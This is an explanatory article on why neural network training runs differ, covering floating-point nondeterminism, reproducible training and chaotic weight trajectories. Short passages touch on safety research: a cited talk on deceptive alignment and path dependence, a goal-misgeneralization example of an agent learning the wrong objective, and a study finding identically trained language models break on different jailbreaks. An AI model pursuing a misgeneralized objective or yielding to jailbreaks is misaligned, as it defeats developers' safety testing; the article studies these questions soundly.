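# Chaotic weight trajectories and similar behaviour: how much chance decides what a neural network learns

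## What does it mean for two training runs to differ in weights but behave alike?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. A small image classifier may have a few hundred thousand of them, and a large language model may have hundreds of billions. The weights begin as random numbers, and training adjusts them step by step until the function does something useful, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting how a text continues. If engineers repeat the same training and change only the random starting values or the order of the data, the two resulting sets of weights differ almost everywhere. The two networks still tend to get about the same score on a test. Different ways of comparing them sometimes give different answers about whether they are "the same" network in any deeper sense.

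### Training as a path through weight space

The loss is a number that measures how wrong a network's outputs are on given data. For a language model, it is large when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, that show whether raising each weight would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Gradient descent moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, computes the slopes again, and repeats. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset at every step would be far too slow, so practitioners compute it on a small random sample, called a batch, which gives a rough estimate of the full gradient. This method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

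The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into steps. In its simplest form, it multiplies the gradient by a step size, the learning rate. Most current optimisers also store information about past gradients. Momentum keeps a running average of them, and the popular optimiser Adam also keeps a running average of their squares. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, give the half-life of such an average as log 0.5 / log β, where β is the share of the old average kept at each step. A gradient's influence on the average halves in about seven steps when β is 0.9 and in nearly 700 when β is 0.999. Two runs with identical weights and an identical next batch can therefore take different steps if their optimisers have stored different averages.

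Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, describe training as one map that the computer applies over and over:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \mathcal{T}(\theta_t;\ \xi_t)$$

Here θ stands for all the weights at step *t*, and ξ for all the random factors at that step, such as which examples are in the batch. The sequence θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … is the weight trajectory, a path through a space with one dimension for each weight.

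A training recipe specifies everything about training except chance: the architecture, the data, the optimiser and its settings. A run is one execution of the recipe, ending in one trained network. The intended randomness comes from a random number generator. The random seed is the number that starts the generator, so the same seed yields the same initial weights and the same data order. To follow the trajectory of the weights, researchers save copies of them during training, called checkpoints.

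In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled ten runs at each of five sizes of language model, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Runs of the same size differed only in their seed. Each run took 143,000 steps, with about two million tokens (words or pieces of words) per batch, and produced 154 checkpoints. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across the seeds of a given size, with two exceptions among the 410-million-weight runs. Judged by accuracy alone, the recipe seems to make nearly the same model each time.

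### Ways to compare two finished networks

The most detailed comparison is weight distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two networks' weights. A distance of zero means that the networks are identical. A large distance is harder to interpret, because many changes to the weights do not affect what the network computes. For instance, swapping two neurons in the same layer, together with all their connections, moves the network a long way through weight space but leaves every output unchanged.

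The *loss barrier* asks what lies between the two networks. Take a weighted average of their weights, sliding from one network to the other along a straight line, and measure the loss of each blended network on the way. In the form that Kwok and colleagues use, the barrier between networks A and B is

$$\max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1}\ \Big[\, L\big(\alpha\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\theta_B\big) - \alpha L(\theta_A) - (1-\alpha) L(\theta_B) \Big]$$

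where *L* is the loss and α sets the mixture. The subtracted terms are the loss one would expect from simply interpolating between the two endpoints, so the barrier is the largest rise above that level. If both networks have a loss of 0.2 and the worst blend has a loss of 1.5, the barrier is 1.3. Some works, *BUMP* (2026) and *Model Merging* (2026) among them, compare the worst blend with the plain average of the two losses instead, which comes to the same thing when the losses are equal.

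Two networks have *linear mode connectivity* when the barrier between them is about zero. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) used classification error instead of loss and treated any rise below 2% as zero, to allow for noise. They trained copies of an image classifier with about 274,000 weights from the same initial weights, varying the data order and the random alterations to the images. The trained networks were right about 92% of the time on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, but somewhere on the line between them accuracy fell to the level of random guessing.

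Two solutions with a barrier on the straight line between them may still be connected by a curved path. Earlier work found such paths, with roughly constant loss, between independently trained image classifiers. The straight line still matters in practice because merging two models by averaging their weights works only if the averaged model also performs well. Weight distance does not reliably predict the size of the barrier. Kwok and colleagues found a strong correlation between the two in small image classifiers, but little or none in fine-tuned language models, which had been trained further on a narrower task.

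Researchers can also give both networks the same inputs and compare their activations, the intermediate values that neurons produce at some layer. A similarity measure has to ignore differences that carry no meaning, but researchers disagree about which those are. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists six families of transformation that researchers have treated as harmless, including reordering and rotation. A common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), avoids having to match neurons by checking whether the two networks place the same pairs of inputs close together.

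Two networks can give matching outputs while their activations are quite different. If their outputs clearly differ, though, their activations must also differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer alone explains the gap. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained pairs of small networks differently at first, then gave them a long stretch of the same training on handwritten digits. Of 20 pairs, 16 met a preset criterion for matching behaviour. The activations in those pairs still carried a measurable trace of the earlier training, and the networks disagreed on about 3.1% of their predictions.

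That last figure is a *prediction disagreement*, the share of inputs on which two networks give different answers. It can be computed without the weights or the right answers, which probably makes it the easiest of these measures to interpret. It also shows how much two networks' answers can differ even when their accuracy is similar.

Suppose that two models each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly. If both miss the same ten questions, they never differ in correctness. If they have no mistakes in common, they differ on 20 questions. If their mistakes are statistically independent, they differ on 18 on average. Klabunde and colleagues put the minimum disagreement at the difference between the two error rates and the maximum at their sum, up to a ceiling of 100%. Very accurate models therefore cannot disagree much on that test. If each is 99% accurate, they can disagree on at most two questions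 in 100.

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, give the example of two fine-tunings of one language model that both reach 60% accuracy but agree on only 20% of their predictions. This is the lowest agreement possible at that accuracy, and it occurs only if the two runs never err on the same example. The agreement they measured on RoBERTa-large, a language model with a few hundred million weights, was higher and varied a lot by task. On a sentiment test, pairs of runs that differed only in seed gave the same answer 98% of the time. On COPA, a small two-choice reasoning test, they agreed 68% of the time, with an average accuracy of 73%. Independent errors at that accuracy would have produced agreement of about 61%, so the runs had rather little in common beyond their score.

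Raw agreement overstates how alike two models are, especially when they have few options to choose from, because they will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Van der Wal and colleagues found a kappa of about 0.5 between seeds of the PolyPythias models at the end of training. On a test with four options and evenly spread answers, two models with that kappa would give different answers to more than a third of the questions.

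The most common way to compare two networks is by average loss or accuracy. This is also the coarsest comparison, because it reduces each network to one number. It is often enough for choosing between training recipes, but it cannot show whether two networks succeed on the same cases or for the same reasons.

Two networks that behave alike on familiar inputs can still differ on *out-of-distribution inputs*, which are inputs of a kind that training did not cover. Every measure above except weight distance depends on the choice of inputs, and researchers usually choose ones that resemble the training data. Klabunde and colleagues warn that high agreement may only mean that the inputs were easy, and that unfamiliar inputs tend to amplify differences. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (evhub, 2022), a talk on the AI Alignment Forum, gives a simple example. A network learns to separate two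 classes of picture. Every training example of one class is blue and has one shape, and every example of the other is red and has another shape. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape both fit the data perfectly, so a network that used colour and one that used shape would have equal accuracy and never disagree on such pictures. If someone swapped the colours, the two networks would disagree on every picture.

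According to evhub, though, networks in this situation always learn the colour rule. Even when the data permit two rules, chance may not decide between them, because the training recipe may favour one so heavily that every run finds it.

### Two kinds of divergence

The word "divergence" has two unrelated meanings in this field. One of them, *trajectory divergence*, is the growing distance between the weights of two runs. It happens in healthy training, and in one experiment by Kwok and colleagues, changing a single weight near the start was enough to cause it.

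*Loss divergence* is a failure of training in which the loss climbs and stays high. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) counts a run as diverged if its loss exceeds its lowest value so far by more than 0.5 nats per token (a nat is a unit of information, like a bit) for at least 600 consecutive steps. Of four language-model runs that differed only in their seed, two diverged and two stayed stable. Chance alone was not enough to cause divergence, since none of the 20 seeds diverged at any model size when the training text was clean, without the noise added for the study. Training settings also matter. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) mapped which settings let small networks train and which made them fail. The border between the two had ever finer detail, so near it a minute change in a setting can tip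 training from success to failure.

Some training runs don't fail outright but have loss spikes, sudden jumps in the loss from which they usually recover. Spikes occur at large scale too. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports handling them with restarts and rollbacks, which return the run to an earlier point, while training a language model with 375 billion weights. The two kinds of divergence may coincide in runs with spikes, since the two outliers among the PolyPythias runs were also the only ones with loss spikes. Most pairs of runs whose trajectories separate never show such instability.

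### Why it matters whether the differences are real

*Path dependence* is the degree to which the final model depends on the particular course of training as well as the recipe. As evhub describes it, runs of the same recipe can produce very different models when path dependence is high, while similar training processes all converge on essentially the same solution when it is low. Researchers dispute whether sensitivity to tiny changes is evidence of high path dependence.

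A *learned objective* is the goal a trained system pursues through its behaviour, which may differ from the goal it was trained on. It is close to the behavioural objective defined in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which is the goal an ideal observer would infer from everything the system does. Evhub mentions a game-playing agent whose task was to fetch a coin that always lay at the edge of the screen, and which learned to head for the edge. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) traces such cases to training feedback that was correct but consistent with more than one goal.

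Chance differences between training runs are already a problem for ordinary predictions. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) considers medical models that perform equally well on average but assign the same patient different levels of risk. Whether the patient is monitored or given intensive care would then depend on which model the hospital happened to install.

Differences in objectives matter more, because developers test a finished model to decide whether it is safe to use, and they retrain often. Thorough tests of one model are good evidence about the next model from the same recipe if the recipe determines the objective, but weak evidence if chance can change it. Matching accuracy scores would not reveal such a change.

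Training runs can end with very different weights but nearly the same scores. This could be because the runs learn the same solution and encode it in different weights, or because they learn different solutions that happen to score equally well.

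## Where do tiny differences between runs come from, and can they be removed?

Two runs of the same training recipe can differ because engineers deliberately build some randomness into training and because processors add more through the way they round numbers. Fixing the random seed usually removes the first kind. Removing the second takes special software, which can slow training down a lot, although this slowdown has shrunk for runs that only need to repeat on one kind of machine.

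### Randomness on purpose

Intended randomness has four common sources, according to Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*:

- **Initial weights.** If all the neurons in a layer started with the same weights, they would receive the same gradients and stay identical, so training starts from random values.
- **Data order.** Shuffling decides which examples share a batch and which batches come first.
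- **Augmentation.** Random changes to the training examples, such as cropping a photograph differently each time, make a small dataset go further.
- **Dropout.** Some recipes switch off a random part of the network at each step, so that it can't rely too heavily on any one part.

Many training recipes use only some of these sources of randomness. The language models discussed below, with about a billion weights, used no dropout or data augmentation, so the seed determined only their initial weights and data order.

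But the same seed does not always produce the same random numbers. Most neural networks are trained on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do thousands of calculations at once. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-1B* that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU generate three different sequences from one seed. Even on a single NVIDIA GPU, where each random number ends up depends on how the software divides the work. Changing the number of GPUs can also change the order of the data, because standard software then distributes the examples differently.

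### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most of the numbers in training in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. The gaps between neighbouring numbers therefore grow as the numbers get larger. Around 100,000,000 the gap is 8, so the format cannot store 99,999,999.

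This makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions:

$$(100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}000) + 1 = 1$$

$$100{,}000{,}000 + (-100{,}000{,}000 + 1) = 0$$

In the first line, the large numbers cancel and leave the 1. In the second, the processor has to store −99,999,999, which it rounds to −100,000,000, so the 1 is lost before the large numbers cancel. The processor rounded each step correctly in both cases.

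The errors are usually much smaller than this. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives the example of eight numbers that should add up to zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different answers, all within about 10⁻¹⁶ of zero. But a training step contains a huge number of additions. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a sum, often of thousands of terms, and the gradient is a sum over everything in the batch. Much of the work also uses 16-bit numbers, which save time and memory but are less precise. In one popular 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.008.

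### What changes the order

Suppose a GPU has to add up 100 numbers and gives one to each of 100 cores. The simplest fast method is for each core to add its number to a shared total as soon as it is ready, using an operation called an atomic add. The hardware ensures that every number is added, but the order depends on which cores finish first, and that can vary each time.

Most GPU arithmetic is repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time. Most GPU programs avoid atomic adds by giving each core a whole sum to compute, or by combining partial sums in a fixed order.

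The main exception in language models is the backward pass of attention. Attention lets a model use information from other tokens in the text, and the backward pass is the half of a training step that computes gradients. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *DASH* that FlashAttention, a widely used implementation, spreads contributions to the same gradient across many cores. By default, the cores add their contributions in whatever order they finish. Large runs also combine gradients from many GPUs, and the order can vary there too.

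Results can also depend on the choice of kernel, the small program that carries out an operation on a GPU. Software libraries often have several kernels for the same operation. When a batch is large, each core can work on its own sums. When it is small, some cores would be idle, so a faster kernel may split each sum between several cores and combine the parts. This groups the additions differently, which changes the rounding. So even if each kernel gives the same answer every time, the answer for one example can change with the size of its batch.

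Different chips can give different answers to even a very small calculation. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) multiplied two lists of four 16-bit numbers and added up the products. The right answer was 0.002. NVIDIA's A100 GPU gave 0.0020, and its L40S gave 0. The lists contained two large numbers that cancelled, and a chip can lose the small products if it adds them to a large one first.

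Rounding gives data order a second way to affect training. Zhuang and colleagues tested this on Google's TPU, a chip whose computations repeat exactly by design. They trained small image classifiers with all 50,000 training images in a single batch, so shuffling could change only the order of the additions. In exact arithmetic that order would have made no difference, but the trained networks disagreed on some predictions.

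### How much rounding alone can change

Zhuang and colleagues also compared the two kinds of randomness directly by training image classifiers several times with only the intended randomness, several times with only hardware nondeterminism, and several times with both. For ResNet-50, a standard classifier, on the large photograph collection ImageNet, average accuracy was about 76.6% in all three cases and hardly varied between runs. But pairs of networks that differed only through hardware nondeterminism disagreed on 14.68% of their predictions, almost the same as the 14.89% for intended randomness alone. Combining the two raised disagreement little, if at all, which fits other findings that different sources of randomness have similar effects.

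Results varied more between runs for some parts of the data than for others. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy on the most variable class had a standard deviation up to 23 times that of overall accuracy. Some of this difference comes from sample size, because each class has only 100 test images and the whole test set has 10,000. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, the rate at which networks missed a trait in men varied 4.6 times as much as the rate for everyone. Men with that trait made up only 0.8% of the training data. The standard deviation of overall accuracy would not have shown most of this variation.

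The best evidence from language models comes from Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They trained a model with about a billion weights three times, with the same initial weights, seed, code and settings. Two runs were on one machine and the third was on another with the same type of GPU. The researchers did not use any deterministic settings.

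Software groups a network's weights into blocks called tensors, and 93 to 96 of the model's 99 tensors already differed between runs at the first step. The differences were about 2.5 millionths of the size of the weights. The training log gives the loss to four digits, and those digits were identical until somewhere between steps 7 and 26, depending on which two runs were compared.

By step 100, the distance between the runs' weights was about 2% of the size of the weights. It was nearly the same whether the runs used one machine or different machines of the same type. The most likely cause is the backward pass of attention, but Chang and colleagues did not isolate it.

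They also trained two same-seed reruns to the end, at 69,369 steps and 100 billion tokens. The original run came from DataDecide, a public collection of language models. They compared the final weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction, as in an exact repeat, and 0 when the directions are perpendicular. The first rerun scored 0.110 against the original, while two runs from different seeds scored 0.0004. So sharing a seed preserved only a little similarity between the final weights.

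| Runs compared | Final distance, relative to the size of the weights |
|---|---|
| Original and first same-seed rerun | 1.34 |
| First and second same-seed reruns | 1.32 |
| Two runs from different seeds | 1.42 |

The two reruns used the same hardware and software, yet they ended almost as far from each other as from the original, which had trained on a different type of GPU with slightly different software. Hardware nondeterminism was therefore enough, without any change in GPU type or software, to produce about 93% of the distance that a new seed produced.

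The loss hardly changed. After step 10,000, both reruns' loss on text that none of the runs had trained on stayed within about 0.011 of the average for three original runs with different seeds. But the reruns differed from the originals in which requests they refused. On this measure, a rerun with the same seed resembled the original barely more than a run with a new seed did.

Rounding sometimes has less effect than a new seed. Chang and colleagues also repeatedly fine-tuned one trained network, which is a much shorter process than the original training. Two fine-tuning runs with the same seed ended 6.4 apart in weight distance, compared with 34.3 when the seed changed.

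### Repeating a run exactly

A run is *deterministic* if it gives exactly the same result every time on the same machine with the same software. It is *bitwise reproducible* if it gives the same result on different kinds of hardware, down to the last binary digit. Donaghy and colleagues stress that a deterministic run is not necessarily bitwise reproducible. It may repeat exactly on one GPU but give a different, equally repeatable result on another.

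Most training software has a deterministic mode, but it only guarantees identical results on the same hardware and software versions. According to *Reproducibility* (2018), part of the documentation for the widely used PyTorch library, identical seeds may not give identical results across versions of the library or types of hardware. A lot has to match even when a finished model is only producing text. The tests in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) gave identical results with the same GPU model, software versions, number format, kernels and division of work between GPUs.

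Bitwise reproducibility requires the same order of operations on every chip. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a library called RepOps that fixes this order where it affects the result. In matrix multiplication, each entry of the result is an independent sum. RepOps always adds the terms within an entry in the same order but lets the GPU compute the entries in any order, so the GPU can still do a lot of work in parallel.

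Even when the order of sums is fixed, different chips can produce different results. Some chips can multiply two numbers and add a third with one rounding, while others round twice. Chips also handle extremely small numbers differently, and Apple's GPUs replace them with zero. RepOps imposes one rule for each case, which often has to be one that the least capable chip can follow. It also computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position, so the random numbers don't depend on how the work is divided.

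Badash and colleagues reproduce the GPU's arithmetic on an ordinary processor instead of changing how the GPU computes. They used carefully chosen inputs to work out how NVIDIA's matrix units order and round their additions, then wrote a program that does the same. It reproduced every test multiplication exactly, including those of matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. This could let an outsider check a computation without slowing the original down, but they tested only matrix multiplication, not a whole training run.

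In September 2026, the company Gensyn released OPEN-1B, a language model whose entire training was bitwise reproducible. It has 1.61 billion weights and was trained on 400 billion tokens with 48 GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues extended RepOps to the whole training process, including the order of the data and the way GPUs combine their gradients. They published the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the training state at each step.

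Anyone can take a checkpoint, replay a step on a single consumer GPU or even an ordinary processor, and see whether the hash matches. The computer works through each of the 48 GPUs' share of the work in turn and combines the results in the original order. Replaying all 80,957 steps would take far too long for one person, so the plan is for many people to check different steps. The team has already tested the method in practice, when engineering problems interrupted the run several times. They compared hashes for the repeated steps to confirm that each restart was on the same path.

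A full audit would establish which data and code produced the model. It could expose a hidden change to the training data, for example, but it would not show that the declared data were free of bias.

### What exact repetition costs

In 2022, Zhuang and colleagues reported that determinism had an overhead of up to 746%, meaning that the slowest case took 746% of the normal GPU time, or about seven and a half times as long. This was a small image classifier with unusually large filters, running on the P100, an old GPU even then. The same network took 241% of the normal time on the newer V100 and 196% on the T4. Ten widely used networks took between 101% and 211% on the P100. The deterministic mode was slow because it restricted the software to fewer kernels, which were often not the fastest.

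Qiang and colleagues found that in typical training of large language models, determinism slows most operations only slightly, but it can reduce the speed of the backward pass of attention by up to 37.9%. Much of that slowdown comes from cores waiting their turn to add to the gradient. Scheduling the cores to work on different parts of the gradient at any one time made the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast as before.

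Deterministic training is becoming standard in industry, according to Qiang and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a large Chinese language model, describes deterministic kernels throughout training and use, with "minimal performance overhead". The kernels also give the same result for a token whatever else is in the batch. This overhead is not directly comparable with the 2022 figures, which came from small image classifiers, but determinism on a fixed set of machines no longer seems very difficult to achieve.

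Training that is reproducible across different hardware is still much slower than ordinary training. In *Verde*, Arun and colleagues measured 67% extra training time for a language model with a billion weights on an A100 GPU, and 374% extra on the smaller T4. OPEN-1B's training software was about five times slower than an optimised ordinary version on its six machines, and 6.8 times slower on one. These figures don't show that the slowdown has grown since *Verde*, because the *Verde* test used one GPU and compared against slower 32-bit training.

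Making training reproducible affected the model itself. OPEN-1B did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit whole numbers, because reproducible 16-bit training would have been about 1.6 times slower still. By the end of training, its loss differed by about 0.2 nats per token from that of an ordinary 16-bit run on the same data. OPEN-1B also trained on only a tenth as many tokens as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and did worse on most tests.

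Exact repetition helps engineers find faults. If a deterministic run fails, they can replay the failure. If they change one setting and the result is different, they know the change caused it and not a difference in rounding.

Deterministic training repeats the same path through weight space because nothing disturbs it, but it remains as sensitive to small changes as ordinary training. If someone changes the seed, the order of two batches or a single initial weight, the new run can still move away from the old one. Ten exact repeats would produce ten copies of one network, so comparing them would not reveal how different the network from the next seed would be.

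## Why does a tiny difference between two runs grow?

Two runs with slightly different weights have slightly different gradients, so they take slightly different steps. Those steps can bring the runs closer or push them further apart, depending on how the loss curves near their weights. Where the steps push the runs apart, each one multiplies the gap, and a rounding error can become a large difference within a few hundred steps. Several groups have measured this growth in small networks, but it is less clear how well the same explanation fits larger ones.

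### The growth equation

The simplest case is plain gradient descent on a fixed set of data. Each step subtracts the gradient, multiplied by the step size η:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Suppose that a second run has weights θ + δ, where δ is a tiny difference. Both runs follow the same rule, so the gap between them changes only because their gradients differ. If δ is small enough, the gradients differ by about Hδ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which gives the change in the gradient when the weights move a little. Subtracting one run's step from the other's gives

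$$\delta_{t+1} = (I - \eta H_t)\,\delta_t$$

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves δ as it is.

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, but there is a simpler way to look at it. At any point in weight space there are perpendicular directions, as many as there are weights, along which multiplying by H just means multiplying by a number λ. This number is the curvature in that direction. It is positive where the loss curves upwards, as at the bottom of a valley, and negative where it curves downwards, as on top of a ridge. One step multiplies the part of δ along such a direction by 1 − ηλ, so the gap grows when

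$$\lambda < 0 \quad\text{or}\quad \lambda > \frac{2}{\eta}$$

Where the curvature is negative, the two runs move apart like balls rolling down opposite sides of a ridge. The gap also grows where the curvature is positive but too large for the step size, because each step overshoots the bottom of the valley and lands higher up the opposite wall. The gap then changes sign and widens with each step.

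For example, if the step size η is 0.1, the threshold 2/η is 20. The difference between the two runs might be 6×10⁻¹¹, which is about the largest error a computer makes when it rounds a weight of 0.001 to 32-bit precision.

| Curvature λ | Factor per step | What happens to the difference |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.2 | Reaches size 1 in about 129 steps |
| 0 | 1 | Stays the same |
| 5 | 0.5 | Halves at each step |
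| 15 | −0.5 | Halves at each step and changes sign |
| 25 | −1.5 | Reaches size 1 in about 58 steps, changing sign each time |

A real difference between two runs has components in many directions. If even one of those directions keeps expanding, the component along it eventually outgrows all the others.

The starting size of the difference has little effect on how soon it becomes large. If the difference grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, one that starts a thousand times smaller needs only about 38 more steps to reach the same size. It also matters little whether rounding disturbs the run once or at every step. If a new error of 6×10⁻¹¹ arrived at each step, always in the same direction, the gap would reach size 1 only about ten steps sooner than with a single error, because the earliest error has had the most time to grow.

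### Where the linear picture stops

The growth equation is an approximation, and its error increases with the square of the difference. It works while the two runs are close enough to have nearly the same curvature. The curvature and the directions in which it is negative also change during training, so a difference may grow along one direction for 50 steps and then shrink. The figure of 129 steps assumes that the curvature stays at −2.

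A model with a single weight *w* can illustrate what happens next. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa, 2025) uses the loss w⁴/4 − w²/2, which has valleys at w = −1 and w = 1 and a ridge at w = 0. Its curvature is 3w² − 1, which equals −1 on the ridge and 2 at the bottom of each valley.

Suppose two runs start close together, one just to the left of the ridge and the other just to the right, with a step size of 0.1. At first, the distance between them grows by about 10% per step. This exponential growth ends as each run approaches its own valley, and the distance levels off at 2. This levelling off is called saturation.

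Suppose both runs start near 0.5 instead. The curvature there is −0.25, so the gap again grows at first. Once the runs pass 0.58, the curvature becomes positive, the gap shrinks, and both runs finish at 1. So early growth does not guarantee that two runs will end in different places.

When the step size η rises above 1, the threshold 2/η falls below 2, the curvature at the bottom of the valleys, so a run can no longer settle there. It alternates between two values. As the step size increases further, the run cycles through four values, then eight, until the motion becomes irregular and never repeats.

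### In what sense is training chaotic?

The standard measure of this sensitivity is the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which two very close trajectories separate:

$$\Lambda = \lim_{t\to\infty} \frac{1}{t} \ln \frac{\lVert \delta_t \rVert}{\lVert \delta_0 \rVert}$$

for an infinitesimally small starting difference δ₀. A constant factor of 1.2 per step corresponds to an exponent of 0.18, and a factor of 0.5 to one of −0.69. A network has as many exponents as weights, and the largest one normally decides how fast a random difference grows. If it is positive, nearby trajectories separate exponentially. If it is negative, they stay close. At zero, they may still separate, but more slowly than exponentially.

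Training lasts for a finite number of steps, so researchers can't take the limit in the definition and instead measure the average growth over some stretch of training. The result depends on which stretch they choose, where the run started and how they define distance.

In everyday use, "chaotic" often just means sensitive to small differences. *Chaotic Dynamics are Intrinsic to Neural Network Training with SGD* (Herrmann, Granz and Landgraf, 2022) uses the word this way but also gives a stricter definition with two more conditions. The system must be able to get from any region of its space to any other, and there must be repeating paths arbitrarily close to every point. Ordinary training does not obviously meet either condition, because it is supposed to settle down and it stops before anyone could check whether it would ever return to where it had been. The rule that updates the weights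 also changes over time, because each step uses a different random batch and the learning rate follows a schedule, as Farid points out in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026). Textbook results about chaos mostly concern a fixed rule.

A positive exponent over a short stretch is therefore weak evidence of chaos in the strict sense. In the one-weight example, two runs on either side of the ridge separate exponentially for a while even at a small step size, yet both come to rest. Jiménez-González and colleagues use the term "transient" chaos for neural networks because the exponential separation they measured lasted only a few dozen steps.

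### Why a linear model behaves differently

A linear model predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of its inputs. If it is trained with squared error, the curvature of the loss is the same everywhere and never negative. The loss is therefore convex, shaped like a bowl, perhaps with some flat directions. As long as the step size is below 2 divided by the largest curvature, a difference between two runs can only shrink or, along a flat direction, stay the same. With random batches, the difference still cannot grow if both runs use the same batches and the step size is small enough for each one.

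Two runs of a linear model separate if the step size is above the threshold, but each run also moves further and further from the best solution, so training fails. In a neural network, two runs can separate while both are learning well.

A network's loss is not bowl-shaped because its layers multiply weights together. The smallest example is a network with two weights, *a* and *b*, that outputs *abx* for an input *x*. It is trained to output *x* itself, with the loss (ab − 1)²/2. When both weights are zero, the loss has a curvature of −1 along the direction in which they increase or decrease together. A run that starts with two tiny positive weights ends at (1, 1), and one that starts with two tiny negative weights ends at (−1, −1). The runs start close together and end far apart, but the two networks compute exactly the same function.

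Gradient descent can be chaotic even on a bowl-shaped loss if the surface has tiny ripples. *Stochasticity of Deterministic Gradient Descent* (Kong and Tao, 2020) studied losses that combine a smooth overall shape with ripples that barely change the surface's height but are so narrow that their curvature is very large. With a very small step size, gradient descent comes to rest in one of the ripples. With a step size too large to follow them, it keeps moving, and over time its positions form a stable statistical distribution, as if someone had added random noise. For losses with a single weight, Kong and Tao proved that this motion is chaotic in a strict mathematical sense, although the calculation contains no randomness. Their proof does not establish whether the losses of real networks have such ripples.

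### What researchers have measured in small networks

Herrmann and colleagues tested whether networks can learn without moving in the directions in which differences grow. They removed the part of each update that lay along directions with curvature below zero or above 2/η. They computed the full Hessian at every step, which limited them to very small networks that classify low-resolution pictures of digits and clothes.

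The networks got stuck at a much lower accuracy than with ordinary training. When the researchers began removing these directions only after several thousand steps, learning slowed from then on. Almost all the directions they removed had negative curvature, since the curvature hardly ever exceeded 2/η. Removing all the directions with positive curvature instead did little harm.

They concluded that training cannot avoid this local chaos without getting worse. Their explanation is that negative curvature marks directions in which the loss can still fall a long way. The sensitivity therefore looks like a side effect of the network needing to move in directions where differences also grow. The experiment does not show that the growth itself helps learning.

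They also followed the exponents over the whole of training. These started above zero and fell towards zero, so separation should be exponential at first and slower later. When they changed a network's initial weights by a distance of 0.1 and trained it alongside the original, the two kept moving apart even after their accuracy had stopped improving. The distance roughly followed

$$\sqrt{\alpha t^2 + \beta t}$$

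where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The βt term describes a random walk, in which independent noise in the gradients moves the runs apart in proportion to the square root of time. The αt² term describes a steady drift, in which the gradients keep differing by a constant amount, and it dominates in the long run. Herrmann and colleagues did not see the distance level off, though they could not rule out that it would with longer training.

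The distance in their main experiment grew only about tenfold, from 0.1 to about 1, which leaves little room for an exponential phase. The evidence for one comes mainly from the exponents, which they computed from the curvature along a single run.

In *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024) looked directly for exponential growth in the distance between nearby runs. They trained a network with 83 weights to tell three species of iris apart, using all the training data at every step so that nothing was random. At a learning rate of 0.01, the distance fluctuated irregularly and then slowly increased, but it did not grow exponentially. This held for starting differences from 10⁻² down to 10⁻¹⁴.

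At a learning rate of 1, differences between runs grew exponentially for a time from most starting points, and the networks still learned the task. The average exponent was about 0.33, which means the differences grew by almost 40% per step during this phase. That average excludes the roughly 10% of starting points where an exponential curve fitted poorly or the exponent was very small, which Danovski and colleagues left out. At a learning rate of 5, the network learned almost nothing.

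In a larger network for recognising handwritten digits, with about 50,000 weights, the runs again separated exponentially near the start of training. This was clearer when fewer weights were disturbed and the initial difference was therefore smaller.

Jiménez-González and colleagues trained a network of the same size at a learning rate of 10, which is far higher than usual. The average exponent was about 0.68, so differences nearly doubled at each step. In the example they show, the exponential phase lasted about 30 steps, which at that rate would multiply a difference by roughly 700 million. They had changed each weight by at most 10⁻⁸, so this is enough to make the difference as large as the weights.

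They then varied the learning rate. At low rates, no starting point led to exponential separation, and at high rates nearly all of them did. Training reached 90% accuracy in the fewest steps at a learning rate of about 7.5, which is also where exponential separation became almost universal. They found the same pattern with other small networks and datasets, though they used much lower accuracy targets for harder tasks.

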